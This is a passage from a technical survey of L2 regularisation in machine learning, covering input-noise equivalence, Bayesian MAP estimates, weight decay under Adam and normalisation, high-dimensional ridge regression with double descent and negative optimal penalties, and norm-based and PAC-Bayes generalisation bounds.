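Bishop's argument requires small noise, plentiful data and a flexible model. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, objected that the curvature term may not cancel in practice, and may encourage sharp curvature if predictions are too high or too low on average. They also pointed out that a slope penalty controls the function only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of each training input. They proposed penalising the Jacobian directly and evaluating it at noisy inputs, which adds a penalty on squared second derivatives.

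*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives another reason to drop the curvature term. The term vanishes when the network fits every training target, because f(x) − y is then zero. The remaining penalty favours functions that are flat around the data. But a flexible enough network can overfit completely and still have zero slope penalty, by passing through every target, including the label noise, with zero slope at each training input.

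Actual noise prevents this only if the training inputs are close together. If f could be any function, the best output at x would be an average of the training targets, each weighted by the probability density of the noise that would move its input to x. For Gaussian noise much smaller than the gaps between inputs, this average is almost exactly the target of the nearest example. Label noise averages out only if s is large enough for the noise around neighbouring examples to overlap. Bishop's expansion also requires s to be small compared with the distance over which the function bends. Meeting both requirements can take an enormous amount of data when the input has many dimensions. Real networks are less flexible than an unrestricted f, so they may smooth over label noise in other ways.

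The accuracy of the Taylor expansion also depends on how smooth the network is globally, as Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) showed in *Noise Injection*. They also showed that averaging over Gaussian noise acts on the loss in the same way as heat diffusion. Camuto and colleagues measured the remainder their formula omits in six-layer networks with noise in every layer. At 250 random initialisations, the penalty was larger than the remainder at every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4, and it remained larger over the first 100 training steps. This supports the approximation early in training, but Bishop's argument concerns the minimum.

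Dhifallah and Lu study random-feature models in which the input noise need not be small. The noise adds the weighted ridge penalty and also changes the effective activation function. The penalty's weighting depends on the activation function, the random features and the noise variance, so input noise does not generally give a plain L2 penalty, even when training adjusts only the last layer.

### The most probable network and the average network

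The MAP estimate for a network still minimises the L2-penalised loss, with the same λ as in linear regression. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, however, and the MAP network no longer has the lowest expected squared error. If the prior and noise model are correct, the optimal prediction at x is the average of f(x) over the posterior, which generally differs from the MAP network's prediction.

Averaging the weights themselves does not help. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that changing the signs of both w₁ and w₂ in w₁w₂x changes neither the function nor its prior probability. Each weight therefore has a posterior mean of zero, and a network with those mean weights would always output zero.

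The MAP estimate also depends on how we write the parameters. If we replace a weight w with its reciprocal, v = 1/w, the prior gives every set of functions the same probability as before, but the density changes because the change of variable stretches some regions and compresses others. Under the prior, the most probable value of w is zero, while the most probable v corresponds to w = ±√2 τ. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a linear model built from bump-shaped functions. Inverting the weights removed the preference for small ones and gave a less smooth fit, although the probabilistic model was the same. Predictions averaged over the posterior would not have changed.

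*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) reports that some critics conclude MAP is not a properly Bayesian estimate, and it proposes a version that does not depend on the parameterisation. A Gaussian belief about the function is therefore not enough to justify the L2 penalty, because the user also needs a reason to maximise the density in these particular coordinates.

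### A penalty on factors

An L2 penalty on the factors of w₁w₂x has a different effect from a penalty on their product, β = w₁w₂. Since (|w₁| − |w₂|)² cannot be negative,

λ(w₁² + w₂²) ≥ 2λ|β|,

with equality when |w₁| = |w₂|. Changing the balance between the factors leaves the function unchanged, so minimising the penalised loss always leads to equal magnitudes. The result is a lasso penalty of 2λ|β| on the slope of the function.

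Suppose the input has a mean square of one and the least-squares slope is b. Ridge regression on β gives b/(1 + λ), and input noise with s² = λ gives the same answer however we factor β. The L2 penalty on the factors instead moves b towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |b| is below λ. With λ = 0.2, ridge shrinks slopes of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.83, 0.25 and 0.08, while penalising the factors gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.

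In the same example, different Bayesian estimates of β can be far apart. If n = 100, σ² = τ² = 1 and b = 0.5, the most probable pair of factors gives β = 0.49, and the posterior mean of β is about 0.48. But the most probable value of β itself is zero, whatever the data, because the product of two independent Gaussian variables with mean zero has an infinite density at zero. With these values, almost none of the posterior probability lies near that peak.

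Kobialka and colleagues extend the example to M hidden units, with f(x) = Σₘ w₁ₘw₂ₘx. The shortest weight vector with slope β has squared length 2|β| for every M. A typical draw from the posterior is much longer when M is large, because the data determine only the sum of the products and each weight keeps a variance close to τ². With M = 100, τ² = 0.1 and β = 1, the squared length is 2 for the shortest solution and about 20 for a typical posterior draw. With many hidden units, the same Gaussian prior therefore leads to a small weight norm in the MAP network but a large one in networks sampled from the posterior.

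In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), the same balancing occurs between the weights entering and leaving each hidden unit. If the biases are unpenalised, the L2 penalty becomes 2λ times the sum, over hidden units, of the length of the incoming weight vector times the length of the outgoing one. This favours networks that use fewer hidden units.

When the factors are matrices, the penalty favours a product of low rank. Let W = ABᵀ, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of A. For a given W, the smallest value of λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is 2λ times the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that every local minimum of the L2-penalised loss corresponds to a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty, where W's rank is limited to the highest that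 A and B allow.

In a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated with mean square one, an L2 penalty of strength λ on both layers lowers each singular value of the least-squares solution by λ and sets those below λ to zero. With λ = 0.4, singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. Penalising W, the product of the two weight matrices, would instead divide all five by 1.4 and leave the rank at five.

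Products like this occur in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each layer multiplies a key matrix by a query matrix, and a value matrix by a projection matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that, in an idealised form of gradient descent, the L2 and nuclear-norm penalties become equal exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded. The effect can therefore begin well before training converges. The researchers also found lower ranks in attention layers trained with weight decay. In some of their language models, this reduced performance, and a separate decay setting for the attention layers had advantages. So a Gaussian prior on individual weights also implies a preference among functions, which the user may not have intended.

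### Networks that ignore weight scale

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each hidden unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. If we multiply the incoming weights by a positive number α, the mean and standard deviation change by the same factor, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, used this scale invariance to show that an L2 penalty on such weights cannot limit what the network represents. If L(w) is the data loss, then

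L(αw) + λ‖αw‖² = L(w) + λα²‖w‖².

Scaling the weights by a small α removes nearly all of the penalty without changing the function, so every function the layer can represent fits within any positive norm limit. The penalised loss has no minimum at a nonzero w, because shrinking the weights always lowers it. Layer normalisation also leaves the function unchanged when all the weights in a layer are scaled by the same factor. The argument does not cover unnormalised layers, which often include the output layer.

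The prior variance τ² of these layers does not affect predictions averaged over the posterior either. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances makes every direction of the weight vector equally likely whatever τ² is, and the function depends only on the direction. The MAP estimate does not exist because the posterior density keeps rising as the weights shrink towards zero.

The penalty can still affect training. In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is perpendicular to w and inversely proportional to its length. If G is the average squared gradient when ‖w‖ = 1, each step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η adds about η²G/‖w‖² to the squared length, while the L2 penalty removes about 4ηλ‖w‖². These balance when

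‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(4λ).

This is van Laarhoven's result that the norm settles in proportion to (η/λ)^(1/4), with the constants for the convention used here. The direction of w changes at an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², which at equilibrium is proportional to √(ηλ). (Van Laarhoven's paper gives √(η/λ), which is inconsistent with its own formula for the norm.) Increasing λ sixteenfold halves the norm and quadruples the effective learning rate. Training experiments can test whether this effect on the learning rate explains the benefit of weight decay in normalised networks.

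### L2 penalties and weight decay under Adam

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Write g for the gradient of the data loss and D for the diagonal matrix of these estimates. Leaving out Adam's averaging of the gradient itself, the update with an L2 penalty is

w ← w − ηD⁻¹(g + 2λw),

and with weight decay, as in AdamW, it is

w ← (1 − δ)w − ηD⁻¹g,

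where δ is the fraction removed at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of λ makes the two equivalent unless the optimiser rescales every weight equally. If typical gradients are 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, the L2 penalty shrinks the second weight 100 times faster in relative terms. Weight decay shrinks both at the same rate.

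The two methods also settle in different places. Adam with an L2 penalty can stop only where g + 2λw = 0, which is the same condition as for plain gradient descent on the penalised loss. With weight decay, the condition is g = −(δ/η)Dw. If D were constant, this would correspond to adding the penalty

(δ/2η) wᵀDw,

which is heavier for weights with larger gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter derived this equivalence for a fixed D and cautioned that it does not apply directly to Adam, where D changes at every step. Read as a Gaussian prior, the penalty would give each weight a variance that depends on gradients measured during training. Nobody could hold that belief before seeing the data.

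Of the two methods, only Adam with an L2 penalty targets the MAP estimate for equal prior variances. Yet Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW had about 15% lower test error on image classification. This is only moderate evidence against the Gaussian prior as the explanation for the benefit, because training may stop before reaching either condition. They also describe Laurence Aitchison's different Bayesian justification, in which the optimiser tracks the best value of each weight as the other weights change. Weight decay then follows from assuming that this best value drifts towards zero between steps.

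For scale-invariant layers, *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) offers an explanation based on training dynamics. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the equilibrium weight norm depends on gradient size, unlike with AdamW. Layers and neurons with different gradient sizes then change direction at different rates, which may be why the L2 version performs worse. The equilibrium also moves when the learning rate changes during training. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) finds that making the decay coefficient proportional to the learning rate stabilises weight and gradient norms and improves performance with the Scion optimiser.

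Weight decay can act as a penalty on the input Jacobian. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) showed this for K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales gradients with an approximate curvature matrix C. With K-FAC, weight decay acts approximately like a penalty on wᵀCw, where w is the vector of weights. For a linear network without biases, whose inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, they proved that one version of this quantity equals the number of weight matrices times the squared input Jacobian. In VGG16, a nonlinear image classifier, trained without normalisation, weight decay reduced the squared Jacobian from 498 to 51 with K-FAC and from 564 to 142 with stochastic gradient descent. Because the size of the reduction depends on the optimiser, a fall in input sensitivity after adding weight decay is not evidence that weight decay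 and input noise are generally equivalent.

### Predictions for networks

In scale-invariant layers, none of the three explanations predicts that an L2 penalty will improve the best function available to the network, so any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training. For other layers, the explanations make different predictions about the trained network.

| Quantity | Gaussian prior | Input noise | Norm limit |
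|---|---|---|---|
| Final weight norm | Small for the MAP network; close to that of a prior draw for posterior samples from very wide networks | No particular value, since large weights are harmless if the slopes at the data are small | A lower norm should reduce the generalisation gap, whichever method produces it |
| Input sensitivity | No separate prediction; it depends on which functions the prior favours | The benefit should follow the fall in the input Jacobian, and penalising the Jacobian directly should work about as well | The layer norms put a ceiling on sensitivity, but actual sensitivity may be far below it |
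| Layers with normalisation | Changing τ² should not affect predictions averaged over the posterior | Noise can still reduce sensitivity, but shrinking the weights cannot | The limit excludes no functions |
| Averaging over models | Averaging predictions over the posterior should beat the MAP network if the prior and noise model are right | No need to average; one network trained with noise should show the benefit | No need to average; one network within the limit should show the benefit |

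## Exact calculations of test error in high-dimensional linear models

The bias and variance formulas for ridge regression depend on the singular values of the input matrix X. When n and p are large, these values have nearly the same distribution in every dataset from the same source. Statisticians therefore let n and p grow together, with p/n approaching a fixed ratio γ, and calculate the limit of the test error. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². The lower end reaches zero at γ = 1, where there are as many weights as examples. If p stayed fixed while n grew, all the eigenvalues would approach one, and the calculation would miss the cases where a penalty matters most.

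### From the linear perceptron to random effects

Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, studied a linear network without hidden layers that learns to imitate a teacher network with fixed weights. Without label noise, the network can recover the teacher exactly once n reaches p. With label noise, test error starts to rise after a finite amount of training, and a suitable weight decay suppresses the rise. Input noise can lower test error in the same way, but noise added to the weights or outputs during training raises it.

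Krogh and Hertz (1991) had already found the best decay strength for such a network. In their units, it is the label noise variance divided by the mean squared teacher weight. If the teacher's weights have no preferred direction, this value does not depend on the eigenvalues of XᵀX. In the convention used here, it is λ = σ²/(nτ²), where τ² is the mean squared weight.

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, calculated the test error for inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, subject to some technical conditions. They assume that every input has a small random effect on the target. The true weights have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have a total expected squared length of α², so each has variance α²/p. With label noise of variance one, the best penalty strength is

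λ = γ/α².

This is the Bayesian value, because σ² = 1 and τ² = α²/p give σ²/(nτ²) = p/(nα²). As in the earlier proof for linear estimators, the weights need not be Gaussian. That proof holds for each X separately, so the best λ does not depend on Σ.

The test error does depend on Σ. For a given X and the best λ, it equals

1 + (1/n) tr[Σ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹],

where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is label noise, which no predictor can avoid. The second, the excess test error, is the posterior variance of the prediction averaged over new inputs. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, the total tends to

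½[1 + (1 − 1/γ)α² + √((1 − (1 − 1/γ)α²)² + 4α²)].

With γ = 0.5 and α² = 1, this gives an excess error of 0.41, compared with 1 for least squares. The earlier calculation with 100 examples and 50 weights gave only 0.33 and 0.50, because it assumed that the inputs were exactly uncorrelated in the training set. Chance correlations make both methods less accurate, least squares much more so. In Dobriban and Wager's simulations, the limiting formulas were accurate with as few as 20 examples.

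Dobriban and Wager also found an exact trade-off between predicting the targets and recovering the weights. At γ = 1 and the best λ, the test error multiplied by the expected squared weight error equals α², whatever the input covariance. Strong correlations between input features make prediction easier, because new inputs vary in few directions, but make the individual weights harder to determine.

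### Double descent

Without a penalty, test error peaks where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly. As the model grows, test error can fall, rise to this peak and fall again, which is called double descent. Test error can also rise as the training set grows. When the number of examples n is close to the number of weights p, some singular values of X are close to zero, and least squares divides the label noise by them. With many more weights than examples, the smallest nonzero singular values are larger again, so the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly amplifies the noise less.

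The following table uses the limiting formulas for independent inputs with variance 1, true weights of squared length 1 and label noise of variance 0.2, the noise level Krogh and Hertz used in their 1991 illustration. "No penalty" means least squares, or the shortest weight vector with zero training error when n is below p. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1.

| Examples per weight, n/p | Best λ | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best λ | Squared length of weights at best λ |
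|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The best penalty removes the peak in test error and makes little difference far from it. No single input-noise variance s² or norm limit matches the best λ for every amount of data. The weights fitted with the best penalty have a squared length of 0.20 when data are scarce and approach the true length only as examples accumulate.

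Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the peak disappears for Gaussian inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Their proof covers every n and p, not just the limit, and every fixed vector of true weights β. Since the inputs favour no direction, the right singular vectors of X are equally likely to point any way relative to β. On average, each direction therefore contains ‖β‖²/p of the squared length, and the best penalty satisfies

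nλ = pσ²/‖β‖².

This is again the Bayesian value, although here the randomness comes from the inputs instead of the weights. The excess error becomes the expected value of

Σⱼ σ² / (dⱼ² + pσ²/‖β‖²),

where the sum runs over all p directions and dⱼ is zero in those without data. Adding an example cannot reduce any of the ordered singular values, so no term can increase. More data therefore never raises the expected test error at the best λ. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the same for any fixed nλ above the best value. They also showed that larger models never do worse at the best λ when each model sees a random projection of the inputs.

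They found a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and label noise whose variance depends on the input, where more data can increase test error even at the best λ. They conjectured that the result holds for correlated Gaussian inputs. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proved the result in the limit of large n and p for a broad class of input covariances, even if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

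### When the best penalty is zero or negative

These results cover cases where either the weights or the inputs have no preferred direction, but real data can have preferred directions in both. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, used ridge regression to predict ten clinical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, and estimated the error by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty was clearly best. With all the genes, the smallest λ they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For another four, a moderate penalty was best but hardly improved on a tiny one. The experiment shows that a penalty can be unnecessary, but it tested only positive penalties, so it can't show whether a negative one would help.

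Kobak and colleagues found that the best λ was negative in other settings too. In a simulation with 64 examples and 1,000 weakly correlated inputs, all with the same true weight, the best λ was −2.3 (−150 in their units, because they sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it). They also trained a model on 64 images of handwritten digits to predict each digit's value from 2,000 random features. The best λ was about −1.25, averaged over the 80 of 100 training sets in which the smallest singular value was not too close to zero.

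A negative λ needs a careful definition when p exceeds n. The penalised loss then has no minimum, because weights in directions without data can grow without limit. The estimator instead comes from the formula

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

which agrees with ridge regression for positive λ. It remains stable below zero as long as nλ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. Reducing λ below zero makes the weights longer than the shortest zero-error solution, and the predictions overshoot the training targets.

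This can help because the inputs may already supply a penalty. Suppose we add q columns of independent random numbers to X, each with variance nλ/q, and take the shortest zero-error solution. The new columns add approximately nλI to XXᵀ, and the approximation becomes exact as q tends to infinity. The weights on the original inputs therefore approach the ridge weights for λ without an explicit penalty. Kobak and colleagues proved this and showed that the predictions also converge to those of ridge regression.

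In the simulation, the inputs have a variance of 101 along the one direction that predicts the target and a variance of 1 along each of the other 999. Those 999 directions act roughly like a penalty with nλ = 999, which shrinks the weight along the useful direction by about 13%. The best nλ for that direction alone would be only about 10. A negative penalty reverses some of the excess shrinkage, but it also enlarges the weights on the 999 useless directions, which adds noise to the predictions. The best nλ, −150, balances these two effects.

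Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out when the best λ is negative in the limit of large n and p. Raising λ always lowers the variance. Its effect on the bias depends on alignment, meaning whether the true weights tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary more. The best λ is negative if the weights are aligned in this way, p exceeds n and label noise is low enough. With enough label noise, it is positive.

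If the true weights are instead larger in directions where the inputs vary less, the best λ is positive even without label noise. The model then cannot learn much of the signal in those directions, and the unlearned signal acts like noise in the others. Wu and Xu proved that the best λ is never negative when p is below n and the test data come from the training distribution.

The best λ can be negative even without perfect alignment. Patil and colleagues give a more general condition, which compares the signal, the noise and the input covariance. In one of their examples, the true weights lie equally along the directions of highest and lowest input variance, and the best λ is still negative when p/n is large enough and label noise is low.

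### What a negative penalty means for the three explanations

A negative λ cannot correspond to a Gaussian prior with equal variances, because the variance τ² = σ²/(nλ) would be negative. The density would increase with the length of the weights and could not integrate to one. One can defend the Bayesian explanation by allowing unequal variances. If the true weights have covariance matrix B, the matching penalty is a positive multiple of wᵀB⁻¹w. Wu and Xu proved that this weighting gives the lowest test error among penalties that share the principal directions of the inputs, provided B shares them too. In Kobak and colleagues' simulation, such a prior would put all the variance along the one useful direction, and the best penalty on that weight would be positive.

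This is a good reply, but users rarely know B, and if they choose it only after finding a negative optimum, the Bayesian explanation did not predict that result. Wu and Xu suggest making the prior variances a function of the input variances, such as a power chosen by cross-validation. In many datasets with more inputs than examples, the high-variance directions are good predictors, so it would be reasonable to assume this before seeing the targets. Even so, the reply defends the general Tikhonov penalty, not the plain sum of squares.

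Input noise cannot have a negative variance either, but the training inputs may already contain more noise than is useful. Suppose noise of variance s² contaminates the training inputs but not the test inputs, and the targets depend on the clean values. With plentiful data, least squares then shrinks the weights exactly as ridge regression with λ = s² would on clean data. Setting λ = −s² removes the shrinkage and recovers the true weights. Here the negative penalty subtracts noise already present, so it is consistent with the input-noise explanation. Kobak and colleagues likewise describe random extra inputs as a way of corrupting X with noise.

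No limit on the weight norm can produce a negative λ, since λ is zero whenever the limit has no effect. The norm-constraint explanation can still account for good predictions without an explicit penalty when p exceeds n. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the zero-error solution with the smallest norm, so training already favours short weights. The explanation has more trouble with cases where lengthening the weights improves predictions, because the sum of squares is then the wrong measure of complexity. Replacing it with wᵀB⁻¹w would help, but the norm-constraint argument provides no way to choose B.

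### Shifted test data and noisy training data

Test inputs often have a different covariance from training inputs, but Patil and colleagues show that this need not change the best λ. If the true weights have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations, and the relationship between inputs and targets stays the same, the best λ is γσ²/α² whatever the covariance of the test inputs. The posterior mean gives the best linear prediction for each new input, so the best λ does not depend on which inputs are more common.

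This result shows that more variation in the test inputs is not a reason for a larger penalty if the targets change along with the inputs. The input-noise argument for λ = s² requires perturbations that leave the targets unchanged, as measurement errors do.

For a fixed β, the best λ can depend on the test distribution. When p is below n, a change in the input covariance alone never makes the best λ negative. When p exceeds n, such a change can make it negative, even if the training inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. This happens if the test inputs vary so much more along β than in other directions that the effect outweighs the label noise. Shrinking the weights then adds more error than it would on the training distribution.

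If the relationship between inputs and targets changes between training and test, the best λ can be negative with any ratio of weights to examples. In one of Patil and colleagues' examples, p is half of n and the true test weights are twice the true training weights, β. If data are plentiful and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, ridge regression gives β/(1 + λ), so λ = −0.5 doubles the weights and matches the test relationship exactly, although nobody could choose this value from the training data alone.

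Patil and colleagues also shifted the test distribution by removing some digits from a test set of handwritten digits. The best λ was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without the fours, 0.00 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. The best penalty for the training distribution can therefore differ from the best penalty for the data on which the model will be used, and cross-validation on the training data would not detect the difference.

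Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, compared two ways of contaminating the training data, adding uninformative inputs and adding uninformative examples, which have random inputs and a target of zero. Both shrink the estimated weights towards zero and can produce double descent. Adding k uninformative examples with independent inputs of variance one adds about kI to XᵀX without changing Xᵀy, so least squares on the enlarged dataset resembles ridge regression on the original one with nλ = k.

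When uninformative examples shrink the weights too much, the best explicit λ can be negative, even with a few independent inputs and many examples. This does not contradict Wu and Xu's result, because the test data are not contaminated. By contrast, the best λ remained positive when Ullah and Welsh added uninformative inputs, because those inputs had the same variance as the informative ones. Kobak and colleagues' mechanism requires the useful directions to have higher variance than the rest.

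### Computing the penalty strength

The formula γσ²/α² does not depend on the direction of β, whereas the condition derived by Timmermans and Alvarez does. Their iterative method of solving this condition takes about as much computation as one extra ridge fit when p is below n, and two when p is above it. On synthetic data, the method gave lower test error than Dobriban and Wager's formula with estimated quantities, particularly when noise was high or there were many weights per example. Timmermans and Alvarez prove that the iteration converges when label noise is small and the true parameters are known. The condition sometimes has several solutions, but choosing the wrong one hardly changed the error in their tests.

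However, their condition minimises error at the training inputs, with fresh label noise. It sets λ equal to σ² times a ratio of positive sums, so its solution is always positive and the procedure cannot find the kind of negative optimum that Kobak and colleagues observed at new inputs.

*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) proposes a method that searches over both positive and negative values of the penalty λ. It considers regression on a small fixed set of features, where λ must stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. In the large-sample version of the model, the penalty multiplies the weight in a direction with input variance μ by μ/(μ + λ). If λ = −0.1, this factor is 1.11 for μ = 1 and 2 for μ = 0.2, so a negative penalty enlarges the weights by a larger factor in low-variance directions.

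Kim and Oh argue that negative adjustments help when those weak directions contain much of the signal, which seems to conflict with Wu and Xu's alignment result. But Wu and Xu consider the total explicit penalty when p exceeds n, while Kim and Oh's theorem concerns adjustments to an estimator that already has a positive penalty, so the total can still be positive after a negative adjustment. In Kim and Oh's tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method had an advantage only under the conditions they had predicted.

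Generalised cross-validation chooses λ without estimating σ² or β. It divides the training error by (1 − k/n)², where k is the sum of the ridge shrinkage factors dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + nλ), and picks the λ with the lowest result. For this to work, the estimate of test error must be accurate across the whole range of λ. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for misspecified high-dimensional linear models. Patil and colleagues point out that a λ chosen this way remains suitable when only the test input covariance changes, provided the true weights have no preferred direction. If they do have one, choosing λ also requires information about the test data.

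### Assumptions behind the formulas

Most of these calculations assume squared loss, label noise of constant variance and inputs that are linear combinations of independent variables. Nakkiran and colleagues' counterexample shows that changing the noise and input distributions can alter the conclusions. They also depend on the loss function. Dobriban and Wager also analysed a classifier that adds λI to its estimate of the input covariance. They describe this penalty as a heuristic because it lacks the Bayesian justification that the L2 penalty has in linear regression.

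The features are also fixed before training. In a neural network, the penalty affects which features the network learns, so it can change both the variances of the last layer's inputs and their alignment with the target. Kobak and colleagues say that their results do not explain highly nonlinear networks. The formulas describe the estimator, not the optimiser's path to it, so they cannot explain benefits that come from changing the effective learning rate.

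## Generalisation bounds built on weight norms and priors

Exact formulas for test error require assumptions about the true weights, the label noise and the input distribution. A generalisation bound assumes only that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. It puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. The limit holds for all but a small fraction δ of possible training sets. Because it has to cover the worst case, it may be far above the actual gap.

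Training fits the weights to the data, so their loss on that data tends to be lower than their loss on new data. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between the two losses for every function in a class at once, including the one that training produces.

### The bound for linear predictors

Give each training example a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the predictor in the class that best matches the signs. The average quality of the match is the Rademacher complexity of the class, and it measures the ability to fit noise. For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B, the best match is

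max (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢwᵀxᵢ = (B/n) ‖Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ‖,

because the best w points in the direction of Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ. The squared length of this sum is on average Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², since the cross-terms have mean zero. If no input is longer than R, that is at most nR². An average length cannot exceed the root mean square length, so the complexity is at most

BR/√n.

The number of weights p does not appear in the bound. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify this proof and the step that bounds the gap in terms of complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most twice the complexity of the losses plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. By a standard lemma, if the loss changes at most L times as fast as the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the predictors.

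Suppose a classifier has B = 5 and R = 1. Its loss is 1 when the score has the wrong sign, 0 when the score has the right sign and a size of at least one, and linear in between. Then L = 1, and the average loss is never below the classification error. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, however many weights the model has. With 100 examples, the first term alone is 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees only what is true of any classifier.

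The bound can still depend on p through the length of the input vectors. If each of the p inputs has a mean square of one, a typical input vector has length √p, and the bound becomes B√(p/n). Bounds based on the number of weights also grow as √(p/n) for linear models, as Wang notes in *Chapter 9 Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class*. The norm-based bound is therefore better only if the input vectors stay short, or if shorter weight vectors suffice as p increases. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) gives a lower bound on the complexity that is tight in its dependence on n and p.

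The bound also implies a penalty strength. Minimising the training loss plus 2LR‖w‖/√n, and ignoring a small correction for not fixing B in advance, gives the same solution as an L2 penalty with

λ = LR/(‖w‖√n).

In the example, this λ is 0.002 for a solution of length 5. For a given length, it falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the Bayesian λ. It minimises a worst-case bound, so it may not give the lowest test error.

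### Products of layer norms

Peter Bartlett proved a norm-based bound for neural networks in a 1998 paper subtitled *The Size of the Weights is More Important than the Size of the Network*. According to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), the bound depends on the sum of the absolute weights at each unit, not on the number of units. It covers sigmoid units but not ReLU units. An L2 penalty controls a different quantity, the sum of squared weights.

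Later bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If the first layer has spectral norm B₀ and ReLU units, an input of length R produces a vector of hidden outputs of length at most B₀R. If that layer is fixed and the output weights have length at most b, the argument for linear predictors gives a complexity of B₀bR/√n. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) contains a short derivation of this kind.

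Each further layer contributes another factor, and letting training change all the layers adds more terms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, quote bounds of the form

(Rd√h / (γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂ × D,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of layers, h their width and ‖W_k‖₂ the spectral norm of layer k. The margin γ is the amount by which the correct class outscores the others on nearly all training examples, and D measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, relative to the spectral norms.

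An L2 penalty limits the product of the layer norms. For a given total ‖w‖², the product of d layer norms is largest when the norms are equal, so it cannot exceed (‖w‖²/d)^(d/2). With five layers, ‖w‖² = 20 caps the product at 32, and ‖w‖² = 40 caps it at about 181. However, halving all the weights of a five-layer ReLU network without biases divides both the product and the margin by 32, so their ratio does not change. The penalty helps through this ratio only if it reduces the product by a larger factor than the margin. In scale-invariant layers, it can shrink the product without changing the function.

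### A Gaussian prior and noise on the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") combine a norm with a prior. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a probability distribution P over weights. After training, the user replaces the trained vector w with a distribution Q around it. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound is

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

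with probability at least 1 − δ. Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's.

Let P be Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² for each weight, and let Q add independent Gaussian noise of variance ρ² to each trained weight. A draw from Q has an average squared length of ‖w‖² + pρ², and its average squared distance from w is pρ². Putting these into the logarithm of the density ratio gives

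KL = ‖w‖²/(2τ²) + (p/2)(ρ²/τ² − 1 − ln(ρ²/τ²)).

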